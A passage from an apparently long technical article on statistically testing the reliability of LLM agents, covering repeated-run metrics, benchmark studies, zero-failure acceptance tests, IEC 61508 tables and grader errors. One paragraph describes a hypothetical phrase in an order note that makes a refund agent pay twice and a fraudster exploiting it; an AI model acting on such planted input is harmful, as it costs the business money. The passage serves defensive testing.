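If four of five runs succeed and *k* is 3, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them contain only successes. The estimated chance that three runs all succeed is therefore 0.4, whereas cubing the success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51. Testers average these estimates over all tasks, and they need at least *k* runs of each task.

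pass^2 is especially useful because it equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of *q(i)*. With only two runs per task, a tester can therefore estimate the ICC by subtracting the squared success rate from pass^2 and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*). Such an estimate is rough unless there are many tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency. For each task, they compute (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of successful runs, and then average the results across tasks. This formula corrects an error that other researchers found in an earlier preprint. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Over many runs, agent A would score 0.81, agent B 1 and agent C 0.88. Agent A scores well because it rarely fails, even though its failures are spread evenly over all requests. An agent that failed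 on every run of every task would score 1. A high score therefore shows that an agent's outcomes are repeatable, but not whether its failures repeat.

### What repeated runs of real agents show

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent serves simulated airline customers. They set the temperature to zero except for reasoning models, which do not offer that setting. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, released in spring 2026. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Some models were more consistent on harder GAIA tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

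Other researchers found errors, such as wrong answers in the answer key, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, leaving 26. A wrong answer key can make a correct agent fail on every run, which looks like a repeating failure by the agent, so testers should read the tasks that always fail before blaming the agent.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer, using tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 70.2 percent of runs and solved 61.2 percent of tasks on all three attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved only 35 percent on all three. GPT-5 succeeded on 57.6 percent of runs and solved 45.4 percent of tasks on all three attempts. Over ten runs, GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of tasks at least once, but only about 36 percent every time.

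The largest set of repeated runs comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 models each attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. The tasks included refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings. Each attempt began with a fresh copy of the database, and a program checked whether the agent had made the right changes and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of runs and solved 47.5 percent of tasks on all 20 attempts. If it had had the same 66.5 percent chance of success on every task, it would have solved almost none of them on all 20 attempts.

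Two smaller studies give similar counts. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran GLM-5.1, a middling model chosen so that its results would vary, five times on 32 scenarios. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning and optimization problems, ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 tasks.

| Source | Model | Kind of task | Runs per task | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
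|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Business requests | 20 | 11% | 78% | 11% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | Desktop use | 10 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | Small coding model | Coding | 8 | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | Coding | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Optimization | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |

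The rows are not strictly comparable, because more runs give each task more chances to produce a mixed result. But the split between varying and repeating failures clearly differs greatly across rows, so no general ratio could replace a measurement on the operator's own agent and tasks. For the small coding model, 81 percent of failed runs were on tasks it never solved, compared with 22 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, which had 20 attempts at each task.

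An agent can also have the same pass rate in two runs but fail different tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests how well agents handle sliders, menus and other parts of a screen. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5 percent of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3 percent of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run. Half of those changed from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

Results for models from autumn 2026 are still sparse, but they include both kinds of failure. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, in which they had to decide whether to proceed, change course or stop. On the tasks where stopping was correct, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on those tasks and steadier on the ones where it should have proceeded, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. On another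 group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had no task that they solved on all three attempts.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five agents five times on 108 tasks modelled on professional work. Depending on the agent, between 18 and 46 percent of tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail from run to run. For an agent based on Claude Sonnet, the variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, an ICC of 0.78. By the formula above, its 540 runs would count as only about 130 independent ones. The researchers excluded runs that failed because of infrastructure, such as a crashed test environment. That makes sense for studying the agent, but the shop's customers would experience those failures too.

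### Failures that depend on the wording

All these studies treat a task as a fixed text, but customers rarely word the same request the same way. If an agent fails whenever a request says "end my plan" and succeeds whenever it says "cancel my subscription", repeated runs of either text will show no variation, but the failures will look random across customers. Whether a failure counts as varying or repeating therefore depends partly on what the tester holds fixed.

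Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models did nearly as well on the reworded τ-bench tasks, but several did much worse on the reworded GAIA tasks. The researchers suggest that an airline request in τ-bench allows few valid actions, so a slight misreading does little damage, while misreading an open-ended GAIA question can lead the agent to a different web search. Most models still performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the format of the data.

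Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 percent to 88.1 percent when he paraphrased the tasks, added irrelevant details and inserted corrections. He ran each setting only twice, which is enough to roughly separate failures that vary from failures that repeat. On travel tasks, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs and succeeded both times on 75 percent of tasks. These figures imply that no task failed twice, so every failure varied between runs. With so few tasks, though, the test could easily have missed a few repeating failures.

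To measure the effect of wording, the shop would need to run several phrasings of each request several times each. It could then split the variation into differences between requests, between phrasings of a request, and between runs of one phrasing.

### Varying failures with systematic causes

Agent C's failures vary from run to run, but they have a systematic cause, an ambiguous deadline rule. Repeated runs help a tester notice the problem, because five runs of an affected request have a 92 percent chance of showing at least one failure, compared with 40 percent for a single run. The tester can also use them to measure how often the agent misreads the rule. But more runs don't make the rule less ambiguous, so the agent would keep misreading it 40 percent of the time until someone rewrote it.

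Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the OSWorld instructions to make the criteria for success explicit without giving away the solution. The share of tasks solved on all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent for GPT-5, from 61.2 to 67.3 percent for Claude, and from 35.7 to 38.2 percent for Kimi 2.5. Some of the original failures had therefore come from vague instructions that the agents interpreted differently on different runs. The researchers took the criteria from the benchmark's own grading code, so a developer without such a clear standard might gain less.

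They also tried to remove the randomness from three smaller open models by setting the temperature to zero and using calculations that do not depend on batch size. The share of tasks solved every time rose from 12.5 to 18.0 percent for OpenCUA and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen. All three models still solved some tasks on only some of their runs, so part of the variation must have come from outside the models. The researchers point to small changes in what is on the screen. Cosmetic changes to the desktop cut Claude's share of tasks solved every time from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

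Whether a failure repeats also depends on the kind of mistake. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis questions about cause and effect, includes three runs of each task. When an agent made a data science mistake on a task, it made one on all three runs 51.9 percent of the time. The figure was 35.6 percent for reasoning mistakes and 8.3 percent for tool or runtime errors. Tool errors are the closest to the random failures in the inversion claim, and a retry is most likely to fix them. Data science mistakes are more like design faults, but nearly half of them did not recur on every run.

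More training can reduce failures that vary between runs but leave many that repeat. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on the 507 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 47.9 to 62.4 percent in bank support. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs barely changed. The original model failed every run on 54 tasks, and the retrained model still failed every run on 35 of them. The observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, although some of those drops were probably due to chance.

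The shop could avoid all of agent B's failures by sending gift card orders to a person, but no such rule would help with agent A. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point in favour of agents that fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks. But until the shop finds the pattern, every customer with a gift card gets a wrong answer from agent B, and asking again does not help.

A test can reveal a repeating failure only if it includes the kind of request that triggers it. A type of request that makes up one in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 200. If it is absent, running each of the 200 requests more times won't help, because, as Milletarì and Kundu write, "more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix".

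## How many runs a statistical acceptance test needs

Suppose the online shop will approve its refund agent only if the agent gets fewer than 1 in 100 requests wrong. The shop draws requests at random from its operational profile, runs each one once and grades the results. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) call this *statistical testing* in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency. They regard it as the only kind of testing that directly supports an estimate of reliability. The number of requests the shop needs depends on the limit, how confident it wants to be, and how many failures it will tolerate in the test.

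### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test tolerates no failures. If the agent fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop wants an agent whose failure rate is at the limit or above it to have little chance of passing. If *C* is the confidence, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of runs:

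*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For a failure limit of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 is 298.07, so the shop needs 299 runs without a failure. For a small limit *p*, the number of runs needed is about 3 ÷ *p* at 95 percent confidence and 4.6 ÷ *p* at 99 percent. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95 to 99 percent takes about 50 percent more.

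| Limit on the failure rate | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Engineers used this rule for conventional software long before language-model agents existed. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) includes among its conditions for using the rule that the program be deterministic and carry nothing over from earlier runs. But the formula itself requires only a new random request and a clean start for every run.

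At 95 percent confidence, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions and submit twenty versions in turn, each with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The shop can keep this chance from exceeding 5 percent, however many versions are submitted, by allowing such an agent a 2.5 percent chance of passing on the first version and halving that figure for each later one. The first version then needs 368 clean runs, the second 437, and each later one about 69 more than the one before.

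Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95 percent confidence differently, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the limit. That reading requires an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the test. If the assessor considers all rates from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the test needs 298 runs, almost the same number as before. An assessor with good reason to doubt the agent would need more runs.

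### The table in IEC 61508

Annex D of IEC 61508-7 applies the same arithmetic to each SIL. The figures below come from the 2000 edition (IEC, 2000).

| SIL | Demands without failure, 95% | Demands without failure, 99% | Hours without failure, 95% | Hours without failure, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
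| 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce this table with 4.6 × 10⁵ hours in the bottom right corner. That must be a misprint, because 99 percent confidence cannot require fewer hours than 95 percent. Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015) does give 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for SIL 1, but its figure at 95 percent is 3 × 10⁵ hours. All of Ladkin's figures are a tenth of Annex D's.

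The difference comes from the choice of limit. For SIL 3, Annex D tests against the strict end of the level's tenfold range, which requires 30,000 demands, while Ladkin tests against the loose end, which requires 3,000. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, suggests that the strict end is used because the software is only one part of a safety function and should use up only a tenth of the function's failure allowance. It also notes that ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, requires only 70 percent confidence. At that level the shop would need 120 clean runs instead of 299. These differences between standards are a good reason for the shop to base its limit on the cost of a wrong refund instead of looking one up under a SIL.

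Annex D covers existing software and describes its method as especially suitable for operating systems and compilers. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2016) calls that advice "woefully misleading". Ladkin objects that an operating system keeps building up internal data from startup to shutdown, so its whole period of operation is one run with one very long input. A log of 100 million hours may therefore hold few independent runs. He thinks the method works for functions that a plant calls on rarely and that must succeed about 999 times in 1,000, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. An agent that handles separate requests is more like the shutdown system than the operating system, so the natural unit to count as a run is a complete task.

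### What a clean test predicts

A clean test says less about the future than its confidence level suggests. The even odds that Littlewood and Strigini found for failure-free hours apply to runs as well. If the assessor considers every failure rate equally likely beforehand, the chance of *n* clean runs is the average of (1 − *q*)ⁿ over all rates *q* from 0 to 1, which is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* clean runs is 1 ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* runs are clean, given that *n* already were:

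(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 299 clean runs, the chance that the next 299 are also clean is 300 ÷ 599, or about 50 percent. This is compatible with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. For example, an agent that fails on average once in 400 runs is well under that limit but will probably still fail at least once in the next 299.

By the same formula, a 95 percent chance that the next *m* runs are clean requires about 19 times as many clean runs beforehand. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, it would need about 19,000 clean runs to be 95 percent sure of a day without mistakes. Approval at a modest limit therefore makes sense only if the shop can find and reverse wrong refunds.

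### Allowing some failures

The zero-failure test often rejects good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5 percent of requests, half the 1 percent limit, passes the 299-run test only 22 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, an agent can fail no more than about once in 5,800 runs.

The shop can reduce this risk by allowing some failures in a longer test. If it allows one, the condition adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

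(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*

A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 percent. Every test in the next table gives an agent with a 1 percent failure rate at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Runs | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
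|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99.9% |

Analog Devices gives a shortcut for any number of failures *f*. The required number of runs is approximately half the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with 2*f* + 2 degrees of freedom, divided by the limit. Statistics tables list the percentile. For one failure and a limit of 0.01, the result is 4.74 ÷ 0.01, or 474 runs.

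Butler and Finelli worked out the same trade-off for flight systems. They fixed the risk of rejecting a good system at 5 percent and calculated how often the test would accept a system ten times worse. A test that ends at the first failure accepts the worse system about half the time. Waiting for a second failure cuts this to about 10 percent, and waiting for a third to about 2 percent.

Before the test starts, the shop must decide how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans to allow none in 299 runs, sees one, and then adds 174 runs to reach the 473 in the table. An agent with a 1 percent failure rate now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent.

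Safety engineers tend to dislike tests that allow failures. Daniels and Tudor say that the reliability models they criticise require a failure-free test, which must start again after any failure. The mathematics doesn't require this, but their position makes sense for conventional software, where a failure usually reveals a specific fault that a developer can fix and should not knowingly leave in place. With an agent, a failure that doesn't recur when the tester repeats the request may have no identifiable fault, so the honest choice is to count it as one of the allowed failures. A failure that recurs on every gift card request is an ordinary fault, which the shop should fix even if the agent passes.

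Allowing failures also treats them all as equally bad. A shop that can absorb a few small mistakes but not a single $10,000 refund to the wrong person could allow five failures in 1,049 runs but reject the agent if any of them is such a refund. That extra rule would not show that such refunds are rare, because 1,049 runs without one support an upper limit of only about 0.3 percent on how often they happen.

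### Stopping early

A tester may want to stop early if the result is clear after 150 runs. However, checking the results as they come in and stopping whenever they look good makes the stated confidence too high. A *sequential test* allows for these repeated checks by setting the stopping rules in advance. The best-known is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s.

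The shop picks a good failure rate and a bad one, say 0.1 percent and 1 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of error in each direction. After each run, the tester updates a score that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. A failure is ten times as likely under the bad rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.303. A success is slightly less likely under the bad rate, so it subtracts 0.00905. The shop rejects the agent when the score reaches 2.94 and approves it when the score falls to −2.94.

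Under these rules, the agent passes after 326 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 255 runs to that requirement. Two failures within the first 185 runs lead to rejection. The conventional test in the table with similar risks allows two failures in 628 runs. The sequential test averages roughly 400 runs for an agent at the good rate and roughly 250 for one at the bad rate. Testing can take much longer if the agent's failure rate lies between the two, so testers usually set a maximum number of runs.

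### Starting again after a fix

If the agent fails the test and the developers change it, the obvious policy is to run the original test again on the new version, as Littlewood recommended. Starting from scratch is not always conservative, as Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 in work on stopping rules that Ladkin and Littlewood cite. It gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores an early failure, which is evidence that the program is poor.

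If the fix to the refund agent achieved nothing, the failure still counts, and the shop needs the 473 runs of a test with one failure. If the failure came on run 10, the shop needs 463 more clean runs, which is more than the 299 in the original test. If it came on run 250, only 223 remain, but the 473 then include 249 successes by a version that no longer exists. Requiring the remaining runs or a full 299, whichever is larger, protects the shop against both a useless fix and a harmful one. The repaired agent is also another version, so the rule of halving the allowance for repeated attempts applies to it too.

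This matters more for agents than for most software because fixing an agent is less certain. A developer who corrects a line of code can usually check that the fault is gone, but adding a sentence about return deadlines to an agent's instructions changes the text the model receives with every request. The change may therefore cause failures on requests the agent used to handle correctly.

### Why agents are quicker to test than flight controls

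Butler and Finelli's test times, which shrink as inputs become rarer, come from a short formula. Let *R* be the time one test takes, *K* the number of inputs the system receives per hour in service, *t* the length of a mission in hours and *P* the allowed chance of failure during the mission. The expected time to see one failure is

test time = *R* × *K* × *t* ÷ *P*

For a flight control program that reads its inputs ten times a second and takes a tenth of a second to process each one, *R* × *K* is 1, so testing is no faster than flying. If *R* grew as *K* shrank, as Butler and Finelli expected, *R* × *K* would stay near 1 and slow systems would lose their advantage.

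An agent breaks this pattern in two ways. It usually has much less work than it could handle. If it receives one request an hour and finishes each one in ten minutes, *R* × *K* is one sixth. A tester can also run hundreds of copies at once, because each copy is a series of calls to a model on shared servers. 200 copies complete 1,200 test runs in an hour, which is as many requests as one agent would receive in 50 days of service.

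Suppose each run takes ten minutes and costs $1, and 200 runs execute in parallel. The table gives the time and cost of a test at 95 percent confidence with no failures allowed.

| Limit on the failure rate | Runs | Time | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 20 minutes | $299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2.5 hours | $2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 25 hours | $29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10.4 days | about $300,000 |
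| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 104 days | about $3 million |

Running more copies would shorten the test but not reduce its cost. With 20,000 copies, the test for one failure in a million runs would take about a day and still cost $3 million. By then the developers may well have moved on to a newer model, and the result covers only the version they tested. For most businesses, this kind of test is practical only down to failure rates of about one in 10,000 or 100,000 runs.

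Parallel runs may also not be independent "with respect to the cause of a failure", as Annex D requires. If the payment service goes down for ten minutes, all 200 runs in progress may fail together, and one outage will look like 200 separate failures. If the service stays up for the whole 25 hours, the test will contain no such failures. The shop can reduce this problem by spreading the runs over several weeks, which the schedule easily allows for all but the strictest limits.

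### Distinct tasks and correct grades

The table assumes 29,956 different requests for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Running 6,000 requests five times each gives 30,000 runs, but if every failure recurs whenever its request is rerun, the repeats add no information and the test supports a limit of only 1 in 2,000.

If only some of the variation lies between tasks, the loss is smaller. At an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5 and five runs per task, the correction factor from the standard error formula is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. So 300 clean runs on 60 tasks count as 100 and support a limit of 3 percent instead of 1 percent.

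The shop can't measure the ICC from a zero-failure test, though, because there are no failures to compare. The safe course is to count tasks instead of runs. If the agent fails a task with probability *q*, its chance of *k* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ᵏ, which is at most 1 − *q*. An agent at the limit therefore has at most a (1 − *p*)ᴹ chance of a perfect record on *M* tasks, whatever the mix of tasks and however often the tester repeats each one. Counted this way, the 300 runs on 60 tasks support a limit of 4.9 percent.

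In a similarly cautious example in Annex D, a program has run at least 7.5 million times at several installations, but the assessor counts 75,000 of those runs, judging that only one in a hundred meets the conditions.

When each task counts once, existing benchmarks can prove little about an agent. The largest set of repeated runs so far covers 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each. An agent that succeeded on every attempt would have shown a failure rate below 0.6 percent on tasks of that kind. A perfect record on the 26 usable airline tasks of τ-bench would show only that the failure rate is below about 11 percent.

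Someone must also grade every result. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection, with every failure recorded and no false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to check a refund, 29,956 results take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. At $30 an hour, that costs about $75,000, two and a half times the cost of the runs. Strigini and Littlewood list cheaper checks, such as comparing the output with that of an earlier system or testing whether it is reasonable. The shop could compare the agent's decisions with those its staff made on the same past requests, if it trusts the staff's decisions.

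An automatic grader with a small error rate can make a flawless agent fail a strict test. If the grader wrongly marks one correct run in 1,000 as a failure, the agent will fail the 299-run test 26 percent of the time and the 29,956-run test practically always. This takes little work to fix, since a person has to reread only the results marked as failures, about 30 in the longer test.

Missed failures are harder to deal with. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures at random, the shop can compensate with about a quarter more runs, or 373 instead of 299. But graders tend to miss particular kinds of failure, and more runs don't help with a kind the grader never notices. A person can check the grader by rereading its passes, but the zero-failure rule applies here too. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes hide a failure, they would have to reread 29,956 and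 find no failures. Planting known failures among the results takes less work. If the grader catches all of 59 planted failures, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of failures like those, but the shop has to think of each kind of failure before it can plant one.

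## Whether the test represents the deployed agent

The 95 percent confidence from a clean test accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, not for differences between the test and the deployed service. The measured rate carries over to deployment only if the requests come from the operational profile, the runs are independent, the agent stays the same, and the grader marks every result correctly. With agents, all four conditions can fail, often without making the test results look any worse.

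### Requests the test leaves out

An operational profile is useful only if someone can draw examples from it. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the draft EU AI Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) ask for a written description of how to collect one random example at a time, clear enough for outsiders to read it the same way. For the online shop, "refund requests that reach the website's chat, from any country the shop ships to, at any time of year" would be better than "customer questions about refunds", which would be too vague.

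Nessler and colleagues also want testers to draw the examples after training, because the result is invalid if any knowledge of them reaches the training data or the engineers. Public benchmarks do not meet this condition, and neither does the shop's own test set once a developer has read the failures and adjusted the agent's instructions.

The time of year a test covers matters because some conditions are rare and affect everyone at once. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it would have failed the next day. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports a rate below one failure in about 11,700 hours. Running a thousand copies over the same four years would not have revealed the fault either. A refund agent tested on requests from March to May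 has not been tested on the extended return deadline that many shops offer at Christmas. Such a gap causes a burst of failures starting on a particular date. The shop can look for it in advance by sampling requests from a whole year and setting the test system's clock to match their dates.

The requests also need to keep the customers' own spelling and phrasing, since rewording alone lowers some agents' success rates.

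If the shop measures each kind of request separately, it can correct its estimate when the assumed mix of requests turns out to be wrong. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. Their method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain, partly from results in other subdomains of the same domain, and weights the rates by how often each kind of task occurs in use. It then gives a range for the probability that a model completes its next *n* tasks without a failure.

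The result is a range because the method uses *imprecise priors*. Bayesian estimates combine test results with a prior belief, and assessors can rarely defend one exact belief, so HIP-LLM runs the calculation for a set of them. Suppose an agent fails 3 of 10 runs, and the assessor's prior belief is equivalent to one to three imaginary failures and one to three imaginary successes. The estimated failure rate lies between 4 ÷ 14 and 6 ÷ 14, or 29 to 43 percent. With 300 failures in 1,000 runs, the same beliefs give 30.0 to 30.2 percent.

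The researchers tried the method on four models and four public benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91 percent of yes/no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55 percent of harder reading questions. Its overall success rate would be 87 percent if the harder questions made up a tenth of the work and 59 percent if they made up nine tenths. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 89 to 85 percent. The 55 percent figure is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere ranks GPT-4o second of the four models on the harder questions, and the other three all scored above 80 percent. The calculation still shows how much the mix of questions can affect the success rate of a model with uneven abilities.

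The weights came from the sizes of the benchmarks, not from records of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also restrict HIP-LLM to tasks that each start in a fresh session, and warn that memory and tool use break its assumptions. The shop can still borrow the practice of keeping a separate failure rate for each kind of request, which lets it recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes without testing everything again.

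No profile covers inputs written to mislead the agent, because their frequency depends on the agent's weaknesses. Suppose a phrase in an order note makes the agent pay twice, and ordinary customers would type it once in ten million requests. A test of 30,000 random requests has a 0.3 percent chance of including it. A fraudster who discovers the phrase may use it 500 times by evening. Daniels and Tudor make the same point about malicious triggers hidden in ordinary software, which can lie dormant for years. The shop therefore needs people to try to mislead the agent. Their attempts can uncover weaknesses, but they do not produce a failure rate. In service, attacks tend to show up as similar wording from a few accounts.

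### Runs that affect each other

Daniels and Tudor also describe a program that counts its uses in a 16-bit number. Its first 65,535 runs all succeed, which by the zero-failure rule supports a failure rate below about 1 in 21,900. On the next run the counter wraps round to zero, and the program is certain to give a wrong output.

Testers usually restart a program before every run so that the runs are independent, as the mathematics requires, but a fault that builds up while the program keeps running will then never appear. Tests of an agent that keeps notes between tasks can miss faults in the same way. The agent might record that one customer received a refund after the deadline as a goodwill gesture, and weeks later treat the note as a rule. Testing two hundred copies that each start with an empty memory will not reproduce this. The sign of such a fault in service is a failure rate that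 rises with the number of tasks since the memory was last empty.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point to a solution from industrial control software, counting a sequence of dependent steps as one trial. If the shop clears the agent's memory once a week, one trial is a week's work, or 7,000 requests. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of weeks contain a failure, the shop would need to test 299 weeks without a failure, or about 2.1 million requests. Clearing the memory after each customer would take far fewer requests to test, so the shop should ask whether the agent needs to remember anything for longer.

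Test requests can also be related to each other. *Taxi* (2026), a tool for analysing agents' records, includes a study of four agents that judged the same 2,737 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. All four misjudged 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. One code repository supplied 29 percent of the warnings but 46 percent of the shared errors. A tester who drew heavily on that repository would mainly measure how agents handle that project's code.

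*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) deals with the problem by using templates, not tasks, as the unit in its statistics. Its benchmark has 201 tasks built from 47 templates. If an agent got a perfect score, counting tasks would support a failure rate below 1.5 percent, while counting templates would support only a rate below 6.2 percent. The shop faces the same choice of what to count if it writes 300 test requests by varying 20 real ones.

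### Changes to the agent

Developers who want to keep old test data after a change have to justify it. This is harder for an agent because any edit to its instructions or tool descriptions appears in every request. To keep an earlier result, they should show that the model would have received exactly the same text and had the same actions available on that request. They can do this by replaying old requests and comparing the text.

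| Change | What it affects | Earlier clean runs that still count |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or edited instructions | Every request | None |
| New tool or reworded tool description | Every request, through the text | None |
| A tool returns dates in a new format | Requests that use the tool | Runs that never called it, as evidence about such requests |
| Higher refund limit, enforced outside the model | Refunds above the old limit | Runs on refunds below the old limit |
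| Customers from a new country | The mix of requests | All, reweighted, plus new tests on the new requests |
| A staff dashboard that the agent never sees | Nothing | All |

Some changes happen without any decision by the shop, such as when a provider updates a hosted model or a supplier alters a tool. The shop can ask for a fixed model version and rerun a set of standard requests every day. With 200 requests, a jump in the failure rate from 1 to 10 percent would be obvious, but a rise from 1 to 2 percent would mean about four failures instead of two, which could easily be chance.

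*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes building such rules into approval. Each profile records, for one deployed agent, how much it may do without a person, the setting it works in, the kinds of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The profile's claim covers an exact combination of model version, surrounding software, tools, credentials and hosting. It has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it, such as a new line of business, a more consequential kind of action or the removal of a critical control.

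A bank could write a profile from its own documents without running the agent, run its own tests on the agent, or have an independent assessor run the same tests. The profile records which of these the bank did and how closely the test setting matched the real one. It also sets minimum requirements, and failing a safety minimum blocks the profile regardless of the average result.

The list includes any change to the model or its surrounding software "that can alter tested behavior". Nearly every edit to an agent's instructions fits that description, so banks would have to renew profiles often or argue about which edits matter. In a footnote, Hsu and colleagues mention the simpler alternative of letting every profile lapse after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on new evidence.

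The conservative rule is to count only clean runs since the last change, which limits what an operator can show about an agent that changes often. At 1,000 refunds a day, an agent that changes every week never has more than 7,000 runs in service between changes, enough to support a failure-rate limit of about 1 in 2,300. If it changes every day, the limit is about 1 in 330. The operator can add test runs before each release, but then has to repeat the full test every time.

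### Wrong grades

τ-bench, the benchmark of simulated airline and retail customers, grades an agent by comparing the final state of the database with a target. Rabanser and colleagues value this because it leaves no room for opinion, but the target itself can be wrong. The 24 flawed airline tasks out of 50 that they left out come from an audit by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, who reviewed every task by hand. In one airline task, the target included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allowed one only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. In a retail task, the customer was supposed to exchange an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy did not allow. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the page for the reduced set of tasks, also mentions requests that refer to past dates and are therefore impossible to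 carry out.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks and ran three models on both versions.

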